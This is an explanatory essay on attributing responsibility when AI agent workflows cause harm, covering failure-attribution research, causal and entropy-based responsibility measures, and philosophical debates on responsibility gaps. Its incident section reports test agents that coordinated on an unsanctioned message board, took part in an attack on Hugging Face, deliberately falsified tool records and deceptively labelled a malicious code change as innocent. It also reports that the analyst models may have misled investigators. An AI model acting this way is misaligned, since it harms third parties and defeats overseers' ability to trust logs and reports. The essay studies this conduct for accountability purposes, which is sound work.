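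Much of the difficulty comes from runs in which several agents make mistakes, because labellers have to decide which mistake was most serious and may reasonably disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible explanations, and that models scored badly on earlier benchmarks largely because those benchmarks accepted only one.

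This is probably part of the reason, but the models were also weak at the task. The labellers agreed far more often than they would by chance, and DeFA found the exact step in about half of the Who&When cases using the same single-answer labels.

Sometimes no step by the agent is to blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A method that always picks a step would have wrongly blamed the agent in all 12. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises developers to keep people involved in attribution, which is sensible, especially when the result could affect someone's job. A person can check a model's suggestion against the evidence.

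### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The hardest published case so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why.

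The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with records or helping other agents. The investigators also read selected passages themselves and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

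The investigators checked whether the record was complete by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their early set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. An investigator who relied on that set would have unknowingly missed the rest. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

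The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, which matters because an agent can only have acted on messages that had already been posted. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When they tested this method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler falsifications, so some of the evidence remained doubtful. An organisation that wants reliable evidence should keep its logs where agents can't alter them.

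The AI analysts made mistakes too. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious code change without making clear that the agent had deceptively labeled it as innocent. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had misled the investigators on purpose.

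The investigators never learned why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also couldn't replay the main model's decisions, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The agreed scope of their investigation excluded causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

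METR's account describes a sequence of events without identifying a decisive error, and one would be hard to find. If one agent had not founded the main message board, others might have gathered on a smaller board that was already about five hours old. When many agents are trying similar things, correcting one agent's step may change very little.

The human decision to approve a restart may have mattered more. Agents had already been using a message board in June. After an outage led to a security investigation in early July, OpenAI moved to a new system, which it says erased the messages, and approved the restart on 7 July. An investigator who examined only the agents' steps would have no reason to ask whether the restart was a mistake. METR's remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it did not judge this.

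## Measuring how much each party contributed

Investigators may know exactly what every person and program did and still disagree about how much each one contributed to the harm. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several ways to quantify this, but each measures something different, so a supervisor can score 100% on one and almost nothing on another.

### Where the "but for" test fails

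Courts often begin with the "but for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without that act. The night clerk's approval passes this test, because the hospital's agent couldn't have merged the two women's files without it.

The test fails when either of two faults would have caused the loss on its own. Suppose an AI agent and an outdated cleanup script delete a company's customer records at the same moment. Each would have deleted them without the other, so by this test neither caused the loss. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives a similar example, in which an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes.

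The test also fails when one fault happens before the other. If the agent deletes the records at 2:00 and the script starts at 2:05, the script finds nothing to delete. The agent clearly did the damage, but its command still doesn't count as a cause under the test, because the script would have deleted them five minutes later.

### What an investigator may hold fixed

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, solve both problems by testing an act under circumstances that may differ from the actual ones. The investigator first builds a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. A model of the second example could have five variables:

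- A is 1 if the agent runs its delete command.
- S is 1 if the script runs.
- AD is 1 if the agent's command deletes the records, so AD = A.
- SD is 1 if the script deletes the records, which happens only if S = 1 and AD = 0.
- L is 1 if the company loses the records, which happens if AD = 1 or SD = 1.

In words, an act is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
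2. The harm depends on the act once the investigator has fixed the variables that are not on the path between them, at either their actual values or other values. With the act in place, the harm must still happen even if she puts steps on the path back to their actual values.
3. The description of the act includes nothing irrelevant.

To test the agent's command, the investigator sets S to 0, as if the script had never run. The company then loses the records only if the agent runs the command, so the command is a cause.

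To test the script, she sets A to 0. The company then loses the records only if the script runs, which looks like the same result. But in the actual events SD was 0, because the script deleted nothing. When she sets SD back to 0, the records survive even though the script runs, so the script fails the second condition.

This works only because the model has a variable for which program deleted the data. Halpern compares this variable to evidence about which side a bullet entered from, which can show who fired the fatal shot. If a workflow's trace doesn't record which command deleted the data, the investigator can't tell which of the two programs caused the loss.

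### When doing nothing is a cause

Supervisors often contribute to harm by failing to act, and many people fail to prevent any given harm. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, where a patient stays ill because his own doctor forgets to treat him. The other 99 could have treated him, so in a model that includes them, their inaction is also a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank situations by how normal they are and let the investigator consider only those at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat their own patients and not other doctors', so only the patient's own doctor remains a cause.

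However, "normal" can mean what people usually do, what morality requires or what the rules require, and these may conflict. Suppose the hospital's rules require the clerk to open both files before approving a merge, but nobody has done so for months. Her approval of the bad merge counts as a cause if we judge normality by the rules, because refusing would have been normal, but not if we judge it by usual practice, because refusing would then have been abnormal.

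Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking. An outside standard makes this harder. For example, a seat belt that broke because it fell below the legal standard could be a cause of a death, while one that met the standard and broke under extreme force would not be. An employer's rule is a weaker standard, particularly if nobody had time to follow it.

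### Degree of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, but Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for each cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the party's act decisive. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1.

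Suppose three reviewers all let a harmful action pass. If a single refusal would have stopped it, each reviewer's decision was already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If two refusals were required, a reviewer's refusal would have stopped it only if one colleague had also refused, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

These scores are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. They also depend on the approval rule. A company could appoint 11 reviewers and require a majority to stop an action, and each would score only 1/6 if all of them let a harmful action pass. The person who chose that rule would score nothing unless the investigator included the choice in the model.

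Other modelling choices matter as well. Chockler and Halpern show this with two children throwing rocks at a bottle, and their results carry over to the agent and the script:

| Model | Agent | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Includes only whether each program ran | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Also includes which program deleted the records | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but the script can't fail without a reason | 1/2 | 0 |

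In the second model, the investigator may keep SD at 0 while imagining that the agent never acted, which makes the agent's command decisive. The third model rules this out, because a working script would have deleted the records. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength because it makes people argue about which model best describes the world. That is reasonable, but two experts can then give a court different scores even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

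Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) says the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. The match may be worse when one party is an AI. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person hacked bank accounts to do it. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause and more blameworthy than the AI. The measure would give both a degree of responsibility of 1 if neither the instruction nor the hacking would have done harm without the other.

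### Blame depends on what the party knew

Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party could have expected before acting:

degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

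The probabilities can reflect what the party believed or should have believed. If a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, she has no blame by the first standard. She may have a lot by the second if the danger is well documented and she could have checked the patient's blood pressure.

Relying on colleagues can greatly reduce a reviewer's blame. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that an action is harmful. If she is the only reviewer, her degree of blame for approving it is 0.1. If two colleagues can also stop the action, and each independently catches 80% of harmful actions, there is a 4% chance that both will miss a harmful one, so her degree of blame falls to 0.004. All three can reason this way, so each would have little blame for approving without looking, even though together they let the harm happen.

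Chockler and Halpern use "blame" as a technical term. They deliberately leave out the party's intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral blame.

### The human share of what a system does

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person contributes on average over many decisions. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. Their formula is:

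human share = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and H(Z) is the total uncertainty about it. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the automation observed, concluded and recommended. If the person always follows the recommendation, no uncertainty remains and her share is zero.

Suppose a system either acts or doesn't, each half the time, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. If the outcome matches the automation's recommendation 90% of the time, whichever recommendation it gives, the remaining uncertainty is:

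−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

The human share is therefore about 47%. If the outcome matches the recommendation 99% of the time, the share falls to about 8%. The human share is larger than the proportion of recommendations the person overrules because we can't predict which ones she will overrule.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon system whose operator had the final word on every attack. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, measured by d′, an operator who made the best use of it had a share below 20%. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful control.

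The share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it, because the model does not include how long she has to respond.

The formula also measures influence, not care. A supervisor who ignored the automation and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model with students who inspected simulated factory items. Defective items tended to be longer, and a red or green light showed whether an automated system classified the item as defective. One system was right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The researchers matched each student's unaided ability to one of the two systems by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped.

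The first experiment had 60 participants and the second had 30. The calculated share assumes that people make the best use of the system, and the measured share comes from the participants' actual decisions. Felt responsibility is each participant's rating of their own contribution, from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Person's ability | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
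| First | Low | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | High | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | High | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Low | Better | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Low | Better, but set to give many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation between calculated and measured shares was 0.98 across the six group averages, and the correlation between measured and felt responsibility was 0.94. But correlations between six averages don't show that the model can predict what any one person will do.

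The calculation was least accurate when people with low ability used the better system. They contributed over 40% when they should have contributed 12%, because they overestimated their own ability. A larger human share can mean worse decisions, since in the first experiment these people would have done better by following the light.

How responsible the students felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If this also happens at work, a supervisor who overestimates an AI agent may feel less responsible than she should. But the students were asked how much they had relied on the system, and no one could get hurt, so the experiments provide little evidence about how responsible people feel after causing harm.

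### Judging a single decision

After an accident, people usually want to know about one decision, not an average. In 2011 UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning, given how many are false.

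Their entropy formula can't measure how much each party contributed to a single event, because one event has no pattern of outcomes. They propose two other measures. The first estimates how much a person's own information, as opposed to the system's, should have influenced her conclusion. It is zero if her information added nothing to the system's.

The second measures how reasonable her choice was, given everything she knew:

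reasonableness = e^(utility of her choice − utility of the best choice)

The best choice scores 1, and a choice 2 units worse scores about 0.14. This score comes closer to what people mean by blame than a causal measure does, because a sensible decision that turns out badly still gets a high score. But utility has no natural unit. If the investigator doubled every utility, the score of 0.14 would fall to 0.02, even though the person's preferences would be the same.

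### Groups of people and AI agents

Several parties may contribute to a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a party as responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. In their example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. If both factories dump their pollutant at the same time, neither counts as responsible, because the other would have killed the fish anyway.

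The order of decisions can change who is responsible. Suppose factory A decides first and factory B knows what A chose. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, neither could have guaranteed that the fish would live. But by holding back, A could have ensured that someone would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that when n parties each act once, one after another, at least one is responsible for any harm at some order up to n.

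This idea suits managers well. One example is a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned a reviewer. However, the proof applies equally to people and software, so the responsible party may be an AI agent, which can't pay compensation or answer to a regulator.

Another approach is to hold a group responsible. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) looks for the smallest group with causal responsibility when no individual has it. It builds on a measure for automated vehicles and robots, in which a vehicle scores higher the more it limits what others can do. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends this measure to continuous movement. Jiang and Naumov object that group responsibility lets members blame one another.

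*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. In its simplest form, the calculation adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order. Each party's share is the proportion of orders in which adding it makes the harm happen. For an AI agent that proposes a harmful action and three reviewers who all let it pass, the results would be:

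| Refusals needed to stop the action | Degree of responsibility: agent | Degree of responsibility: each reviewer | Shapley value: agent | Shapley value: each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

Shapley values add up to 1, which makes them more convenient for dividing a bill, but they can hide how much power each party had. When any reviewer could have prevented the harm by refusing, each still gets only a quarter of the responsibility.

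*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring each party for each harm along several dimensions, with weights for how much each dimension matters. It recommends recording the weights, which would let others see and challenge them but wouldn't show that they were right.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) scores how independent each agent is of its supervisors, partly by the proportion of variation in the agent's actions that comes from its own policy and from beliefs its supervisors can't access. It would be hard to blame a supervisor for that variation, but calculating the proportion requires a causal model of the whole group of humans and agents.

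### One clerk, several scores

The hospital case shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose the agent examines pairs of similar records and proposes merging half of them. The clerk sees only the proposed merges and refuses 1 in 100. She knows that 1 proposal in 2,000 would harm a patient. Her scores for approving the bad merge could change greatly even if she acted no differently:

| Measure | Clerk's score | What could change it |
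|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | A cause | Not a cause if a second clerk also approved the merge and one approval was enough |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 with the same second clerk |
| Degree of blame | 1 in 2,000 | Over 99% for approving 10,000 merges unread, if the harm is injury to at least one patient and reading would have prevented it |
| Human share | 4% | 100% if the investigator counts only the proposed merges |

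The human share changes so much because the agent makes the same recommendation for every proposed merge, so any variation in their outcomes must come from the clerk.

Her manager, who ignored her warning about the number of prompts, has no score if the model leaves him out. If the model includes him, and she would have read the files and refused the merge if there had been fewer prompts, his degree of responsibility is 1, the same as hers. His degree of blame for the months of unread approvals is also over 99%. Chockler and Halpern's measures leave out the main difference between them, which is that he could have reduced the prompts or hired another clerk, while she could only ask him to.

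The clerk's 4% is also hard to interpret. The hospital may have given her a job nobody could do, or she may have clicked "yes" without looking even though she had time. A clerk who approved everything would have a share of zero, so an investigator who used the share to measure blame would assign none to the least careful supervisor.

A low share doesn't mean her review was useless either, because the formula gives a refusal that saves a life no more weight than one that delays paperwork. If she had refused only the harmful proposals, she would have prevented every injury, but her share would have been only about 0.3%.

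## When no person seems to be responsible

Investigators may establish how much each party contributed to a harm and still find nobody who deserves blame for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap when the harm nevertheless seems to call for blame. They disagree about when such gaps occur, whether AI creates new ones, and whether they are always bad.

### What blame requires

Most accounts of blame require both control and knowledge. The person must have been able to weigh the reasons for and against an action, and to act differently. She must also have known the relevant facts, or should have known them. The "should have known" condition prevents people from escaping blame by not looking. For example, the hospital's night clerk can excuse wrongly merging two patients' records by saying she had no idea it could happen if the hospital never offered training on patients who share a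 name, but not if she skipped that training.

Control and knowledge come in degrees. A clerk with two seconds to answer a prompt has some control over the outcome, but much less than one with two minutes and both files open.

### Machines that learn while they work

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that some machines leave nobody who meets these conditions. The user of an ordinary machine can learn from the instructions what it will do, so she takes on responsibility when she uses it. She is at fault if a candle burns down her house, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes. Occasionally neither is to blame. If a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay, society accepts the loss.

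Now imagine that the rover steers itself. It records what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to choose a route, and falls into a hole. The technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover based its decision on things it learned after it reached Mars. The general argument is:

1. It is unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control.
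2. A machine that learns while it works keeps changing its own behaviour. It learns partly by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works, and neither its maker nor its user can predict them.
3. When one of these errors causes harm, there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

Matthias argued that having a person check the machine's decisions is not always a remedy, because supervision is impossible when the machine works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks. Supervision can also defeat the machine's purpose, as in one of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist to check its diagnoses.

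The second step is the weak point. People may be able to foresee a kind of error even when nobody can predict the particular one. We blame a drunk driver even though she doesn't know whom she will hit. Matthias dismissed statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because they don't guarantee that no error will occur. But blame for taking a risk doesn't depend on certainty about the outcome. A company that gives an AI agent permission to delete the only copy of its customer records can't predict which command will delete them, but it can easily foresee the loss. Matthias's argument therefore works only when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm.

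Many current agents also differ from his rover in that developers finish training the underlying model before releasing it. These agents are still hard to predict, since a small change in the instructions or files can change what they do.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also seem to disappear when many people are involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980. He argued that because many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it.

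Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and overconfidence all contributed.

An AI workflow could fail in the same way. A supplier's search tool drops middle names, an engineer sets the threshold for a matching record slightly too low, a manager gives the clerk too many prompts, and the clerk approves a bad merge that leads to a patient's injury. Each mistake would have been harmless if the other three parties had done their jobs well. All four controlled their own part and could have known better, but none of them seems to have done enough wrong to deserve blame for the injury.

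Matthias's problem would remain even if one person built, owned and supervised the machine, so the two problems need different remedies. Putting a named person in charge of the whole workflow helps with the problem of many hands, because it becomes her job to notice how small faults combine, but it won't make the agent predictable. The problem of many hands is also easy to exaggerate. The four people may not deserve blame for the injury, but each can deserve some blame for their own careless work.

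### Four kinds of gap

So far this section has discussed only cases where no one seems to be to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that AI can weaken four kinds of responsibility, and that a remedy for one may not fix the others.

A **culpability gap** is a case in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. For example, an agent that runs a warehouse might learn to save time by restacking goods at night, and a stack might then fall on a worker. The supervisor saw only normal stock reports, and the engineers had tested for every fault they could reasonably think of. Such gaps matter because people who expect to have an excuse have less reason to be careful. Victims may also go uncompensated, and people with no proper target for their anger may blame a scapegoat.

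In a **moral accountability gap**, people can't explain their decisions to each other. A doctor who approves an agent's diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient what it was based on. The patient then goes without an explanation he could reasonably expect from a doctor, even if he isn't accusing her of anything.

A **public accountability gap** arises when officials can't give the public the explanations they owe. For example, a caseworker might approve an agent's proposal to stop someone's benefits under rules that a private contractor turned into software. If the contractor won't disclose how the software works, neither the caseworker nor her minister can explain the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that such systems move discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts whose work the public rarely sees.

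An **active responsibility gap** exists before anything goes wrong, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or can't fulfil it. A manager who designs an approval screen may believe that her job is to make it fast and that safety is the supervisor's concern. A supervisor may know that she should pause the agent but give in to a boss who wants the backlog cleared.

This last gap differs from the others because neglecting a duty is usually a reason for blame. If the manager ought to have known that safety was partly her job, she is to blame for the harm that follows.

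Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the four kinds to criticise simple remedies. A fund that pays every victim would leave the benefits claimant without an explanation. Software that explains its decisions would help her, but an explanation after the event doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them.

### Meaningful human control

Their own proposal is to design workflows so that people keep "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The idea is that being present isn't enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the system but hardly controls it. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions:

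- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons were different, it would behave differently. "The system" here includes the people and the organisation as well as the machine.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and can't do. She also recognises that others may hold her responsible for what it does, and is able to live up to that role.

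A supervisor who approves hundreds of prompts a day may fail both the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. We can test for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether her answer changes. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands did almost exactly this, and most testers approved the commands despite a very good reason to refuse. But the automated check blocked most of the same commands, so the workflow as a whole can track people's reasons fairly well even when its supervisor doesn't.

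Tracing depends more on her working conditions than on the number of prompts. At the pace of people who had the linked summary in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewing 300 prompts would take nearly three hours, which is possible if reviewing is her main job but unrealistic on top of a full day's other work. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a similar danger for people who supervise swarms of rescue drones. They may keep formal responsibility but lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

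If the supervisor fails the tracing condition, somebody else may still meet it, such as a manager who set up the approvals and knows that people click through them. The worst arrangement splits the requirements between people, so that the managers understand the system but don't care enough about safety, while the supervisor cares but lacks the skill or time. Then nobody meets the condition, even though the workflow formally has plenty of oversight.

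Applying the tracking condition is also difficult because we must decide whose reasons count. A workflow that responds perfectly to a hospital's wish to clear its backlog may still fail to respond to a patient's interest in safety. Baum and colleagues discuss Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that the system must respond to reasons that are actually good, not just those that motivate the people in charge. But a good reason, such as avoiding injury, may be a reason for everyone, so we can't tell who is responsible from the fact that the system tracks it. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to roles. For example, everyone has a reason to want a student to do well, but her supervisor has a duty to see that she gets advice.

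### Is there a gap, and is it bad?

Several philosophers think the worry is misplaced. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility takes several forms and that people can respond to harm in many ways, such as demanding an explanation, insisting that someone put things right, or correcting the machine. When one response doesn't fit, another usually does. On this view, a gap appears only if we equate responsibility with blame.

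This is persuasive for most failures at work, where people mainly want to know what happened and stop it happening again. It is less persuasive for the injured warehouse worker, who might receive an explanation, a repaired system and an apology and still feel that something was missing. Whether he would be right depends on how much resentment and similar feelings matter to responsibility. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, identify this question, which is much older than AI, as one of the central unresolved ones.

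Peter Königs (2022) allows that responsibility gaps may occur but asks what would be bad about one. Nobody deserves blame when lightning kills a walker, and we don't regard the lack of a culprit as a second misfortune. If the worry is that victims won't be compensated or that companies will be careless, insurance and inspections may deal with it better than blame would.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related argument in 2016, comparing autonomous machines to bridges. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, as long as the builders took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept autonomous machines on similar terms, if the machines reduce the total risk, keep each person's risk low, and fail as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, the way engineers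 have for bridges. Letting experts decide what is feasible could also allow a profession to excuse itself. For this reason, courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

The comparison with lightning fails in one important respect, because blaming a company may make it more careful. If a company could excuse itself by using an agent it didn't understand, it would have a reason to avoid learning about the agent. Königs's challenge is therefore strongest for harms that nobody could have prevented at reasonable cost by learning about the agent.

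John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some decisions are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, as when two patients need the last intensive-care bed. The person who decides may feel guilty for years, and handing the choice to a colleague only shifts that burden to them. Handing it to a machine could spare everyone, but only if we accept that nobody will be responsible for the result.

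However, someone still has to tell the machine what to prioritise. Danaher's proposal replaces a painful decision about two patients with an earlier one about a general rule. That may well be easier to live with, but the result still comes from a human decision. The argument also covers very little of what AI agents do, since most of their choices, such as which patient records to merge, aren't tragic.

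Other critics object to the vocabulary. *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that the word "responsibility" hides moral differences that more precise terms would reveal. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) would replace the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about misplaced control. This is useful advice for investigators, who can work out a repair from "the clerk couldn't see the files" but not from "there is a responsibility gap."

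### Blaming those who set up the workflow

A more common reply is that the people who chose to use the system are responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. On this view, the commander is responsible because he knew he couldn't predict what the weapon would do and sent it anyway.

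Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. But Uber had decided to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona had allowed such tests to attract technology companies. In their view, Uber and Arizona both bear some moral blame, at least until they can show otherwise, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

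In supervised workflows, the case for holding someone responsible is often stronger against those who designed the supervisor's job than against those who chose the agent. A new agent may fail in ways nobody has seen before, but psychologists have known for decades that people miss rare faults and check reliable machines too little. An employer who relies on one busy person to approve hundreds of prompts could have foreseen that she would miss a bad one.

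The conditions for blame apply to employers and designers as well as to the supervisor. If they tested the agent properly, gave her a manageable job, and then met a kind of failure that nobody had imagined, they have the same excuse as she does. Knowing that AI is unpredictable isn't enough to make them blameworthy. Everyone who introduces a new technology knows that something unexpected might happen, so by that standard they would all be blameworthy for every accident.

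A fairer test is whether people could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to take precautions. A company that knows an agent may delete data can keep backups, even if it can't predict which command will do the damage. Knowing only that something may go wrong isn't enough to choose a precaution. This test still leaves some gaps in responsibility, though far fewer than Matthias expected.

There may also be nobody left to blame. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They suggest giving such agents a limited legal status, much as maritime law lets a court seize a ship whose owner is out of reach. A court could then use the agent's money to compensate the victim, but nobody would answer for the harm in any other way.

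### What a supervisor owes before anything goes wrong

All these arguments start from a harm and concern who is to blame for it. Baum and colleagues start earlier, with the normative agenda, meaning the terms a person sets for an agent before delegating work to it.

The example of the research-group leader shows why checking individual actions is not enough. Her agent declines meetings on her behalf, and each refusal makes sense because the time is taken or the request came late. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising them, but she could not have noticed the problem from any single refusal.

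An agenda has four kinds of content. For this agent, it might include:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the diary workable, and put students ahead of journalists |
| Limits on authority | Decline meetings, but never send out an unpublished manuscript |
| Considerations for cases the rules don't settle | Students depend on her advice, and colleagues on her discretion |
| Triggers for escalation | Ask her before turning away a third student in one week |

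She can't anticipate everything, so a large part of the work is revision. She may not realize that she wants students to have priority until she sees the agent turning them away. If she still can't oversee the agent properly, Baum and colleagues hold that she shouldn't use it yet.

When harm does occur, the parts of this process help to show who should answer for it:

| What failed | Who answers |
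|---|---|
| The agenda left out something her role required | The person who delegated the work |
| The system couldn't turn a good agenda into instructions for the agent | The provider |
| The agent did not follow the agenda | The provider |
| Nobody read the records properly | The person who delegated the work, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

More than one party may have to answer for what happened, and each owes a full explanation. Unlike the shares in the Shapley calculation, a party's duty to explain doesn't shrink when others have it too.

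The group leader can answer in several ways. She might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it. She might offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda was faulty but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have known. She could show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. She could also apologise. The neglected student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent turned him away.

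The hardest case is a harm that she could not have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and she had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues reply that her earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. She could guard against leaks in general without foreseeing this particular leak of a manuscript, and protecting her colleagues' work was part of her role.

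This reply is convincing for familiar kinds of harm in unfamiliar forms, which probably include most of what goes wrong with office agents. It ensures that somebody owes an explanation, but not that anyone is to blame, and Baum and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Tigard would probably be satisfied with that, though the injured warehouse worker might not be.

Agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A company could write a thoughtful agenda, log every inspection and never change anything as a result. A useful check is to ask when an inspection last led to a revision.

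The hospital night clerk's duty is less clear, since she didn't set the agent's terms and had already warned her manager about the prompts. If the duty not to use a system that nobody can oversee applies to her too, she should have stopped approving merges she hadn't read. The workflow would have waited, and duplicate records can usually wait until morning. But this would require the most junior person involved to risk her job over a fault that her manager knew about and could have fixed.

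## Whether the nearest person gets too much of the blame

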